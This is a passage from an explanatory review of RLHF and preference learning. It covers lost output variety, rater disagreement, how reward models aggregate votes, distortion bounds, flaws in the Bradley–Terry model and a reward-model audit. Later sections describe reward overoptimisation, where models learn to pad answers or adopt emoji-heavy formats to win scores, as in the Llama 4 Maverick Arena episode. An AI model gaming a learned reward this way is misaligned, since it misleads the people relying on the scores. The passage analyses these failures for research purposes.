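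Springer and colleagues propose a more thorough change that begins before post-training. They start each document in the base model's training data with a note describing its topic, type of text and other content, so the model learns to write a note and then a text that matches it. During SFT, they train the model on the text but not on the notes, so it learns what a good answer looks like while its choice of subject stays as broad as before.

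This method reduced variety only about a sixth as much as ordinary SFT in the best case, and larger models did better instead of worse. On stories, a model with 2.5 billion parameters kept roughly 85% of the variety that SFT would have removed. But developers have to train the base model in a special way, so they can't apply the method to an existing one.

### Can a narrowed model still take the other side?

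Loss of variety matters most on questions where people reasonably disagree. Think lost 78% of the base model's variety on a set of conversations about contested topics, but Karouzos and colleagues could not tell which opinions had disappeared. A narrow default might also be harmless if the model could still express another view on request. For example, a chatbot that usually suggests recipes with meat is still useful to vegans if it leaves out the meat when they ask.

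In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether this ability survives. They used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite sides of a cultural value, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained models to always choose one side, covering both sides of six values. They used SFT on all three of their models (GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4), and also tried DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1.

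After SFT on only a small part of the data, the models chose the favoured side on nearly every new question, as intended. More worryingly, when the researchers described the opposite value and told the models to answer according to it, the models did so easily at first, but as training went on they increasingly gave the favoured answer whichever side the researchers requested. This also happened on questions about work and family, which the training had left out. Under both RLHF and DPO, the problem was worse when the KL penalty was weaker.

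The models might have understood the request and given their trained answer anyway. To check, the researchers asked them only to identify which answer expressed a given value. This ability declined at nearly the same rate, and when a model failed to identify the right answers, it could rarely give them on request. On some questions, though, a model identified the right answer but did not give it.

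The damage was largely reversible. The researchers took the most heavily trained Llama models, which scored close to zero on both tests, and gave them a little SFT on identifying which answer matched which value. Both scores rose above 90%, and the models mostly kept their trained default. This shows that a developer can give a model a firm default without permanently removing the alternative. It does not prove that poor recognition had caused the models' failure to follow instructions, since the two kinds of prompt had similar wording and practice on one could have helped with the other.

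The experiment was deliberately extreme. Real post-training mixes many aims, and here the researchers chose the favoured side themselves instead of collecting people's preferences. They also trained the models only on multiple-choice questions. The models' ability to argue the other side lasted longer when they answered in their own words, and some could still make a case for an answer they no longer chose from a list. That ability also declined with more training.

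Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to prevent the narrow default. The developer specifies how often each viewpoint should appear, and the objective penalises departures from those shares as well as from the starting model. They prove that the best solution leaves the mix of answers *within* each viewpoint exactly as RLHF would have it, and changes only how often each viewpoint appears:

new share ∝ (share under RLHF)^(1 − α) × (target share)^α,

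where α runs from 0 to 1 as the new penalty gets stronger. If RLHF would give one view 98% of the time and the target is an even split, then α = 0.5 gives 87.5% and 12.5%. In a preliminary test on a Llama 3 model, they rewarded one side of one value and set a target for a different value. The model adopted the rewarded side on the first and moved closer to the target on the second. The method leaves it to the developer to decide what the right shares are.

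## What happens when evaluators disagree?

A standard reward model gives each answer one score, whoever is asking, even though people often disagree about which answers are good. Averaging their judgments can remove disagreement caused by error, but when people want different things, it can produce a model that suits few of them.

### How often do raters agree?

The labellers who trained InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group without a screening test, and its members agreed 77% of the time. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues did not filter crowdworkers by agreement, and these workers matched the company's researchers on only about 63% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

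Some recent papers report higher agreement. *TaP* (2025), a framework for generating preference data, reports nearly 80% agreement between people on 300 pairs of answers. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people relabelled comparisons that already had human labels, and matched those labels 81% of the time in one group of tasks and 76% in another.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report high agreement among evaluators in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a dataset from Nvidia, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They collected three to five judgments per pair of responses, kept the three that agreed best, and dropped the pair if even those three were far apart. They attribute the high agreement partly to this filtering and to strict recruitment. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) kept the disagreements in two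 other datasets and found kappas of only 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

An agreement rate also reveals little about the kind of disagreement. If raters agree 73% of the time, each may pick the better answer 84% of the time and make a mistake on the rest, since 0.84² + 0.16² is about 0.73. Or they could all agree on 46% of pairs and split evenly on the other 54%. More labels would correct the mistakes in the first case, but in the second they would only confirm that raters are divided.

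### Errors, unclear requests and different tastes

To find out why raters disagree, Zhang, Wang and colleagues read examples from both datasets. Raters had clearly diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The team sorted the causes into ten types, and one disagreement could have several. The most common types were:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
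| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

Raters disagreed about which answer was better when someone asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer had 356 words and the other 53, and neither choice is a mistake. They also disagreed when a user told the model to pretend to be a database server. One answer described the server and the other acted it out, and both are reasonable readings of the request. Their disagreement about refusals, for example when a user wanted ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government, is closer to a disagreement about values.

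The researchers conclude that most disagreement comes from people's individual preferences. Classifying the causes of disagreement also required judgment. When three of the researchers labelled the same examples, their agreement, measured by kappa, was just under 0.6.

Some disagreement comes from the question that developers ask. *Safe RLHF* (2023) found that crowdworkers agreed 61.7% of the time when they gave one overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, agreement rose to 69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety. An overall preference requires weighing helpfulness against safety, and people weigh them differently. Even with separate questions, crowdworkers disagreed on about a third of pairs.

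Other recorded preferences may not be preferences. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no opinion on. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for such answers in two datasets where people gave scores out of 100. In PRISM, a collection of rated conversations with chatbots, one person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, another gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. When two requests had the same meaning, the same person's scores differed by more than 30 points about 17% of the time.

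They then classified 44 cases from PRISM in which the same person had given identical answers very different scores. They attributed 25 to the lack of any real preference, 14 to opinions formed on the spot, and 4 to faults such as careless reading. Only one looked like a genuine but unsettled view.

Such inconsistency does not simply average out. In PluriHarms, the less consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether removing them would produce a better reward model. Someone whose scores drift on a 100-point scale might still choose quite consistently between two answers shown side by side. The researchers accept that preferences are probably stable when one answer is clearly better.

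Consistency checks can miss differences in how raters interpret the criteria. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can be perfectly consistent while judging different qualities.

Replacing human evaluators with language models reduces disagreement but does not eliminate it. *TaP* reports over 90% agreement between AI annotators. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that pairs of AI annotators gave conflicting safety labels to 10–20% of samples, even when both models came from the same family.

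Whether a disagreement counts as an error also depends on what raters are supposed to do. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes raters who extend the designers' own judgment, raters who provide evidence about what is good, and raters who have the authority to decide. Ouyang and colleagues wanted labellers to apply the researchers' criteria, so a labeller who did not follow those criteria was wrong. Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" and hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd. If raters instead represent the public, a rater is not wrong just because most others disagree, and the developer needs a fair way to settle the conflict.

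### Who the raters are

Early RLHF relied on small, unrepresentative groups of labellers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* (2024) reproduces figures from a voluntary survey of InstructGPT labellers, in which 47% of respondents were aged 25 to 34 and 89% had an undergraduate or master's degree. Stiennon and colleagues surveyed 21 of their labellers and found a range of backgrounds, though skewed towards White and American people.

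Newer public datasets draw on far more people. HelpSteer3 used over 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. It required relevant degrees for science questions and work experience for programming, which makes the annotators better judges of a proof or a program but not more typical of chatbot users.

Outsiders know much less about the raters behind commercial models. Lambert reports in *Preference Data* that professional workforces produce the data for the most popular models, and that as of 2026 no developer of an open model had released all of its human preference data along with the methods used to collect it.

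### Does tuning shift a model's opinions?

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared the answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with Americans' answers to opinion polls. The base models' opinions were closest to those of people with lower incomes and moderate politics. The opinions of OpenAI's tuned models were closer to those of liberal, well-educated and wealthier people. The shift toward well-educated people, at least, fits what is known about InstructGPT's labellers.

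This is good evidence that opinions shift during post-training, but not that RLHF causes the shift, because the tuned group included models with only supervised training. One of these was text-davinci-002, which Janus had wrongly attributed to RLHF.

A much larger study, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), found a gap between recent models and the public. It surveyed 15,000 people across nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers to everyday requests, such as requests for travel advice. The answers differed along two dimensions from the World Values Survey: traditional versus secular values, and security versus self-expression.

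People within each country varied widely, but all 21 language models in the study gave mostly secular and self-expressive answers in English. By the researchers' measure, the models matched only 41% of people's preferences. The bias was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models leaned the other way in Hindi. The study did not compare the models with their base versions, so it can't show which part of training caused the bias.

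It does show how a model that gives a narrow range of answers can limit the next round of feedback, since raters can only choose between the answers they see. When a model produced four answers in the usual way, the set included one expressing traditional values only 15% of the time and one expressing security values 30% of the time. Raters who would have preferred such an answer usually had no way to show it. Asking the model for four answers that represented diverse values raised these figures to 60% and 53%.

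The team then tried to train Llama models towards each set of values. Fine-tuning on ordinary answers barely changed the models' behaviour, even when the answers came from 21 different models. Models tuned on the more varied answers won about 70–90% of comparisons with the originals. GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and judged the results, so this shows that training can pick up a preference when the data contain it, but not that people liked the outcome.

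### One score for everybody

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when evaluators disagree, a reward model trained on their combined comparisons ranks answers by a voting rule called the *Borda count*. An answer's Borda count here is the share of comparisons it would win against a randomly drawn alternative. The theorem assumes unlimited data, an equal chance of drawing any pair, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

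Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the minimum of the Bradley–Terry loss, nudging an answer's score up or down cannot help. For each answer y, this requires that

average over z of P(y preferred to z) = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)),

where z is an alternative drawn at random. The left side is y's Borda count. The right side gets larger as r(y) rises, so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

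The Borda count favours answers that do fairly well against many alternatives. This can be a sensible way to find a compromise, but Halpern and colleagues note the classic criticism that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

Scoring answers by their average win rate can also give strange results when some answers are near copies. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer X to answer Y, so X wins. Now add Y′, a slightly clumsier paraphrase of Y that everyone likes a little less than Y. X still beats each of the others 60% of the time. Y beats X 40% of the time and beats Y′ every time, an average of 70%, so Y now has the highest score even though nobody has changed their mind about X or Y. This is a practical concern because language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer.

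Developers often take a majority vote on each pair of answers before training, which changes the ranking rule again. Halpern and colleagues explain that the reward model then follows the Copeland rule, ranking answers by how many majority contests they win. A 51% majority counts as much as a unanimous one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found signs in practice that information about disagreement is lost. One large public reward model gave its favoured answer an 84% chance of winning when raters agreed on a preference, and 76% when most of them had called the pair a tie.

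Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Most of its customers come from wealthier families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. RLHF therefore teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. This benefits the majority slightly but may do serious harm to the students who need the money.

RLHF does not always have this problem. The same paper proves that, under mild conditions, the scores rank answers by average value if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. This assumption would hold if raters were merely erratic to the same degree about everything. It fails for the Pell Grant, where opinions about one piece of information depend on income.

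### A mild majority and a strong minority

A small example shows what a comparison can and can't reveal about the strength of a preference. Suppose there are two answers and two groups of users:

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of users | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 40% of users | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.36 | 0.70 |

B has nearly twice the average value of A, although most users slightly prefer A. Suppose each person chooses by their own Bradley–Terry model, picking A with probability σ(β × (their value for A − their value for B)). The *steepness* β describes how sharply their choices respond to a difference in value. Unlike λ, which the developer sets, β is a property of the people choosing.

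At β = 10, members of the majority pick A with probability σ(1), or 73%, and members of the minority almost never do. A therefore wins 0.6 × 73%, or about 44%, of all comparisons. At β = 20, members of the majority pick A with probability σ(2), or 88%, and A wins 53%. The last two columns below show the result of RLHF with λ = 0.1, starting from a model that gives each answer half the time.

| β | Majority picking A | A's share of all wins | A's frequency after RLHF | Average value after RLHF |
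|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 42% | 4% | 0.69 |
| 10 | 73% | 44% | 8% | 0.67 |
| 20 | 88% | 53% | 76% | 0.44 |
| 100 | almost 100% | 60% | 98% | 0.37 |

The starting model has an average value of 0.53. RLHF raises this average at β = 10 and lowers it at β = 20, even though people's values are the same in both cases.

The difference comes from noise in people's choices. People who are nearly indifferent often pick the answer they like less, so their votes partly cancel, while people who care a lot choose the same way nearly every time. How consistently people vote therefore reflects how much they care. As β grows, raters discriminate more sharply, and those with a faint preference vote as consistently as those with a strong one. The count then becomes a plain majority vote, which can make the outcome worse on average.

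The developer cannot tell from the final count which situation they are in. At β = 20, A would also win 53% of comparisons if every user valued it about 0.006 more than B, and then A would be the right choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no deterministic method can always rank answers by their average value, even with unlimited anonymous comparisons. Their proof covers raters who always choose the answer they value more, so it does not depend on noise.

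### How much can be lost?

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) worked out how large the loss can be. They divide the best achievable average utility, where utility is the value of an answer to a user, by the average utility that a method delivers. The method's *distortion*, a term from voting theory, is the largest ratio that any population of users could produce. In the example at β = 20, RLHF without a KL penalty would always give answer A, so the ratio is 0.70 to 0.36, or about 1.9.

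Their model assumes that each answer is worth between 0 and 1 to each user, that these values are comparable between people, and that everyone chooses according to a Bradley–Terry model with the same β. The main bounds apply to one prompt at a time, in the limit of unlimited comparisons, and assume that the trained model can produce any distribution of answers. They replace the KL penalty with a fixed limit on the KL divergence, which they prove is equivalent for their purposes.

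**Every method has some distortion.** If each user supplies one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (β / 2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β)).

This is about 1.08 at β = 1, 5 at β = 10 and 10 at β = 20.

The proof constructs a population in which both answers in any comparison are equally likely to win. Suppose that β = 10 and that 1% of users value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0. The other 99% value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at about 0.002. The strong preference of the 1% exactly offsets the weak preference of the 99%. The special answer has an average value of 0.01, five times that of any other, but the data don't show which answer it is. With many answers to choose from, a method will almost certainly miss it.

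If each user makes two or more comparisons, a method might find the special answer from patterns in individual users' choices. The bound then covers only methods that give little probability to an answer that loses to every other answer head to head. RLHF, DPO and most well-regarded voting rules meet this condition.

RLHF can do much worse. Without a KL limit, its distortion is at most D² and, for large β, at least about β. With a KL limit, its distortion can grow exponentially in β.

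The proof uses three answers, a, b and c. In a numerical example with β = 10, 3 users in 10,000 value b at 1 and the other two answers at 0. Everyone else values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. The average value is about 0.1 for a and 0.0003 for b. In the comparison data, c appears about 22,000 times as often as a or b.

Nearly every comparison involving a or b is then against c, and both nearly always lose. But b wins about 0.035% of the time, because a few people like it a lot, while a wins only 0.027%, so the reward model scores b above a. People prefer a to b 73% of the time, but the two are compared too rarely for this to affect the scores much.

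This would do no harm if the model could give c, the best answer. But suppose the starting model almost never writes c and splits its answers between a and b. A limited KL budget can't make c common, but it is enough to move all the probability from a to b. RLHF does so, and the average value is then more than 300 times lower than it would be with a.

Gölz and colleagues also show that if developers choose the two answers in a pair together instead of independently, RLHF's distortion can be unlimited. They point out that Arena fits the same kind of score to its users' votes and favours new and highly ranked models when choosing pairs. Its rankings may therefore have the same weakness.

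### Nash learning

*Nash learning from human feedback*, a method proposed by Munos and colleagues, uses the probability that people prefer one answer to another instead of giving each answer a score. It treats training as a game between two models, each trained to produce answers that people prefer to the other's while staying within the KL limit. The solution is a distribution of answers that no other model within that limit beats more than half the time.

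In the three-answer example, a beats b in 73% of direct comparisons, so the method selects a. Gölz and colleagues prove that the method's distortion is never more than D, which is the best guarantee any method can achieve. This bound holds for any population, starting model and KL limit in their framework, regardless of how many comparisons each user makes.

The proof is short. For any two answers x and y with average utilities U(x) and U(y), straight lines drawn above and below the logistic curve show that

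P(x preferred to y) − ½ ≤ β × (U(x) / 4 − k × U(y)), where k = (σ(β) − ½) / β.

The same inequality holds on average for two distributions of answers. The Nash solution wins at least half the time against the best permitted distribution, so the inequality's left side is at least zero. The best average utility is therefore at most D = 1/(4k) times the Nash solution's.

Nash learning does not solve the problem in the example of the mild majority. With only two answers and no KL limit, it picks the one evaluators prefer more often, so at β = 20 it chooses A, just as RLHF does. It has a better guarantee than RLHF against extreme losses, but that doesn't establish that it gives better answers in ordinary use.

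### A reply in defence of RLHF

The exponential example depends on a severe mismatch, because the comparisons were mostly about an answer the starting model almost never gave. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the compared answers come from the starting model. Haghtalab took up the question again in 2026 with three new co-authors. Their paper, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues), concludes that RLHF is a "decent utilitarian aligner", meaning it does reasonably well at raising average utility.

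Their theorem concerns RLHF with *reward clipping*, which keeps scores from becoming too extreme. Let B be an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency in the comparison data and its frequency in the starting model. If evaluators choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, the distortion grows roughly in proportion to βB for a representative range of KL penalties. When the two distributions match, it grows only in proportion to β, and no method can improve on that by more than a constant factor.

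B is a logarithm, so moderate mismatches add little to it. An answer that is four times as common in the data as in the model contributes log 4, or 1.4. In the three-answer example, answer a makes up half of the starting model's output but only about one in 22,000 of the answers in the data, which is a gap of about 9.3 on the log scale. The gap for answer c is even larger.

This makes the exponential result much less worrying for developers who compare their own model's answers. Lambert says developers usually aim to do this, because preference data work better when they come from the current model or a closely related one. The mismatch is likely to be greater for teams that rely on public datasets such as HelpSteer3, which contains answers from 17 models. Zhang, Milli and colleagues recommend using varied answers, which also creates some mismatch on purpose, though probably a modest one.

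The reply does not remove the loss that every method shares. At β = 10, even the best possible method can lose a factor of five in average utility in the worst case. Anonymous comparisons don't contain enough information to do better, so improving on this limit requires different data.

### What could be done instead?

One remedy, proposed by Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, is to record how long people take to choose as well as what they choose. People tend to decide faster when they care more, so in the example the minority would pick B quickly, while the majority would hesitate. The paper proves that, with enough data, choices and times together reveal the average preference, even if each anonymous person chooses only once.

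The proof assumes everyone needs the same amount of evidence before deciding. The researchers tested the method on simulated data and on an experiment about choices over time, not on chatbot answers. A rater may take longer simply because an answer is long, although the researchers discuss how to allow for processing time.

Developers could also publish individual labels instead of only an average or a majority vote. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues for this, and notes that HelpSteer2 first came out with only mean scores, with individual scores added later. In Zhang, Milli and colleagues' dataset, Community Alignment, at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions differ on the same prompt.

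With such data, a developer can fit several reward models. *Safe RLHF* used separate models for helpfulness and harm, which made it possible to adjust the balance between the two during training. Someone still has to choose the balance, but separate models make that choice visible.

*Personal rewards* go further by fitting the answer to the user. In the two-answer example, giving each group its favourite would produce an average value of 0.76, better than giving everyone B. But the developer would need data to tell which group a user belongs to. The median rater in Community Alignment had 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM. Letting users state their preferences in the prompt is simpler, but works only if the model can still follow them after training. Personalisation also makes sense for disagreements about how long an answer should be, but not for disagreements about whether a vaccine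 works.

Another approach is to predict a distribution over scores for each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's data, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful help, an ordinary reward model trained on all the data preferred the harmful answer to the safe one 25% of the time. When they used distributions and ranked answers by the low end of the range, the figure fell to 13% in the better of two versions. Accuracy in judging helpfulness on ordinary prompts fell only from 68% to 66%. They did not test chatbots trained with these reward models.

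Zhang, Wang and colleagues also trained reward models to predict distributions, and these recognised pairs on which people disagree better than standard ones did. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) applies the idea to language models that act as judges, training them to predict how opinion would split instead of naming one winner. When the prediction shows a split, a developer could have a chatbot ask what the user wants or offer both views. The prediction does not determine which answer to give when the chatbot must choose one.

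### Is average utility the right goal?

The distortion results assume that a model should maximise average utility. This requires a common scale, on which B is worth twice as much to a member of the minority (1) as to a member of the majority (0.5). Economists have long disputed whether such comparisons make sense. Someone who rejects them could reasonably say that A should win because 60% of users prefer it.

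Even with a common scale, a high average can hide a group that gets nothing. Suppose 60% of users value one answer at 1 and the rest value it at 0, while everyone values a second answer at 0.55. The first answer has the higher average, 0.6, but a developer who wants the model to be useful to everyone would choose the second.

Siththaranjan and colleagues worry about the influence of people with extreme preferences. Average utility gives full weight to the students who badly need to hear about the Pell Grant, but it gives the same weight to a small group just as eager for a chatbot to repeat its prejudices. The Borda count tends to play down strong feelings of both kinds, which limits the influence of fanatics but also ignores some people with a great deal at stake.

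## Does the reward model measure what people want?

Critics often conflate different faults in reward modeling, but a remedy for one may not help with the others. For example, if a chatbot trained with RLHF starts to pad its answers, the padding could have several causes. Raters may have chosen long answers for reasons that the Bradley–Terry model can't represent. They may have been choosing the more informative answers, but the reward model learned to reward length instead. Or length may have been a fair sign of quality in the answers they compared, but stopped being one when the chatbot learned to write far longer answers.

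### What the Bradley–Terry model assumes

The model turns choices into scores by assuming that:

- every answer to a prompt has a place on one scale;
- preferences are transitive, so if people prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C;
- the chance of choosing one answer over another depends only on the difference between their scores.

These assumptions lead to exact predictions. If people pick A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, each gap in score is 1. The gap between A and C must then be 2, so people should pick A over C 88% of the time.

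The disagreements among raters described in the previous section are evidence against a single scale. Raheja and Pochhi state that human preferences can also violate transitivity, forming cycles when different qualities decide different comparisons. Suppose answer A is slightly more accurate and slightly longer than B, and B is slightly more accurate and slightly longer than C. A rater who prefers shorter answers but overlooks small differences in length may pick A over B and B over C for accuracy, then pick C over A because A is much longer. No set of scores can reproduce these choices. Raheja and Pochhi do not estimate how common such cycles are among chatbot answers, so it is hard to say how serious the problem is.

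A group's preferences can also form a cycle when no member's do. If a third of the group ranks the answers A-B-C, a third B-C-A and a third C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. If each pair were compared equally often, the reward model would give all three answers the same score and predict an even split for every one.

The third assumption fails for near copies. In the earlier example, 60% of people preferred X to Y, and everyone preferred Y to a clumsier paraphrase of it. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that almost everyone prefers X to the paraphrase, but only 60% do. A tiny difference can decide between two versions of the same answer but matter little in other comparisons.

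Careless mistakes cause a different problem. The model allows for mistakes, but in the model they become very rare as the gap in quality grows. A rater who clicks the wrong button by accident is just as likely to do so when the gap is large. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 20–40% of the pairs in real preference datasets are noisy.

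Suppose 30% of labels are flipped at random. A preference that 95% of people share then appears in only 68% of labels (0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 5%), and the gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers shrinks from 2.9 to 0.75. A preference that 55% share appears in 52% of labels, and its gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.08. The reward model still ranks the answers in the same order, but no gap can exceed log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, so the scores can't fully reflect how much worse a terrible answer is.

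Wang, Liu and colleagues correct for this by building the mistakes into the loss. If Δ is the score of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one, and η is the share of flipped labels, their loss is, apart from a constant,

−log((1 − η) × σ(Δ) + η × σ(−Δ)).

The ordinary loss gives the most weight to pairs that the reward model ranks very wrongly, which are often mislabelled. The corrected loss gives them little weight.

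The correction assumes that each pair has a right answer, so it can do harm when people have different preferences. In the moon-landing example, 55% of people preferred the friendly answer B to the plain answer A. If a developer assumes that 40% of labels are flipped, the correction treats this as a 75% preference and raises the reward gap from 0.2 to 1.1. At λ = 0.1, B would appear about 35,000 times as often as A, instead of about four times as often without the correction.

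### Which wrong assumptions do harm?

No simple formula describes human choice exactly, so it matters which errors a method can tolerate. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) studies this question for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from how they act. Researchers in that field often assume that people choose each action with probability proportional to exp(β × its value). With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with steepness β.

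They proved that getting β wrong is harmless, because it only multiplies all the inferred values by a constant and leaves their order unchanged. In RLHF, this rescaling is equivalent to changing λ. But a wrong β is the only error that is sure to preserve the whole ranking of possible behaviours. If a developer needs only the best behaviour, the method tolerates many more errors. For example, it still works for anyone who takes the best action more often than any other and has some chance of taking each of the others. A method that assumes people always act optimally tolerates no error at all, which favours the Bradley–Terry model.

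The first paper classed an inferred reward as either equivalent to the true one or not. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), the same researchers measured how far apart the two could be. They found that a tiny error in the model of behaviour can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. Someone who is almost indifferent between two options acts nearly the same way whichever one they slightly prefer, so a small error can reverse the inferred preference. A tiny error in the assumed rate at which people discount the future can also make the inferred reward nearly unrelated to the true one.

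These are worst cases, and the measure of distance ignores how much is at stake. Reversing a weak preference counts as a large error, though it would do the person little harm. The results also apply to RLHF only by analogy. A rater who compares two finished answers doesn't have to plan ahead, so a mistake about discounting should matter much less.

Developers cannot solve the problem by using the same data to learn how people choose. Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that one set of observations, even combined with a preference for simple explanations, is not enough to recover both what people want and how they choose.

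### Rewards for length and format

Even with a correct model of how people choose between responses, a reward model can learn the wrong preferences from their choices, for example because it has too little data. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reward models of all sizes did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons barely improved the models, but training on 8,000 different comparisons did improve them.

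More data does not help if the comparisons leave unclear why people preferred one answer to another. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model can predict many choices correctly by rewarding length, but it will then also reward padding. To train it to distinguish information from length, developers need comparisons in which the shorter answer is at least as informative as the longer one.

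People also like length for its own sake. Lambert says in *Lecture 9* that votes on Arena keep showing that average users prefer longer answers, which seem more thorough and trustworthy. A reward model that learns this preference has measured users' choices correctly, whether or not the longer answers serve them better. As with Stiennon and colleagues' summaries, length can explain part of RLHF's advantage without explaining all of it.

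RLHF can amplify a small bonus for length or confident wording. If a reward model adds 0.1 to the score for every extra 100 words, and two answers are equal except that one is 300 words longer, then at λ = 0.1 RLHF multiplies the longer answer's probability relative to the shorter one's by 20.

Format can have a similar effect. In April 2025, Meta advertised its Llama 4 Maverick model as second on Arena. As Lambert recounts, the company had entered an experimental version that gave long, enthusiastic answers full of emoji. The released version had a more reasonable tone and ranked far lower when Arena tested it. The two models may have differed in other ways, so the drop does not measure the effect of format alone.

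### An audit of one reward model

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examines what a reward model learned from Anthropic's public preference data, a set of 160,800 pairs of conversations. The team compared two small reward models from the OpenAssistant project, one of which had been trained on these pairs and other data. GPT-4 Turbo labelled each conversation for 19 features. The data was meant to teach two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness. The other 17 included surface features such as eloquence and a positive tone. The team used regression to estimate how much each feature added to the reward score.

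Training on Anthropic's data mostly had the intended effect. Before training, a harmless conversation scored 0.85 points lower than a harmful one with the same other features; afterward, it scored 2.09 points higher. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81 points, which was still noticeable given that scores ranged from about −8.5 to 6.2.

Yet in 26% of pairs, the trained model gave the higher score to the conversation people had rejected. The table compares the trained model's rankings with those of the earlier model. The last column covers only pairs in which GPT-4 Turbo rated one conversation better than the other.

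| Did the score match the human choice? | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after training | 48% | 86% |
| Only after training | 26% | 74% |
| Only before training | 8% | 47% |
| Neither before nor after | 18% | 34% |

In the last group, GPT-4 Turbo usually sided with the reward model against the human label. Some of these labels were probably mistakes, though the two language models might share a bias. GPT-4 Turbo also found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of the dataset, so many pairs were close. The 26% is therefore a poor estimate of how often the reward model was wrong about what people wanted.

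The team also had a language model rewrite 1% of the pairs, changing the tone but keeping the meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human choices fell by three points. The odds of a new error rose by about 13% when the preferred conversation became less positive, and by about 12% when the rejected one became more positive. The reward model was somewhat sensitive to tone. The audit covers one dataset and reward models with only 435 million parameters, so current reward models may behave differently.

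### What accuracy can and can't show

Benchmarks such as RewardBench test reward models in much the same way, by counting how often they score the better of two answers higher. The result depends on who decides which answer is better. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 73% of the time. At that rate, a perfect reward model would match about 84% of individual labels if all the disagreement came from random mistakes, but only 73% if labellers were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest. A model that scores 73% could therefore be perfect or 11 points below the best possible score. Benchmarks with carefully checked answers avoid this problem but have to leave out many of the questions on which people disagree.

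Accuracy gives some indication of how a reward model will perform in training. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons perform equally well under optimisation, whether they reached that loss through size or through more data. But testing a reward model on ordinary answers can't show how it will score the unusual ones that a chatbot may learn to write to get a higher score.

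### Overoptimisation

Researchers use the term *overoptimisation* for training a model to score so high on a learned reward that its true quality falls. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An overoptimised chatbot earns high scores on new prompts too, but the scores no longer track what people want.

Measuring this with people would take an enormous number of judgments, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as a stand-in. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The team trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons, then optimised a language model against the smaller models. They scored the results with the gold model to track how "true" quality changed.

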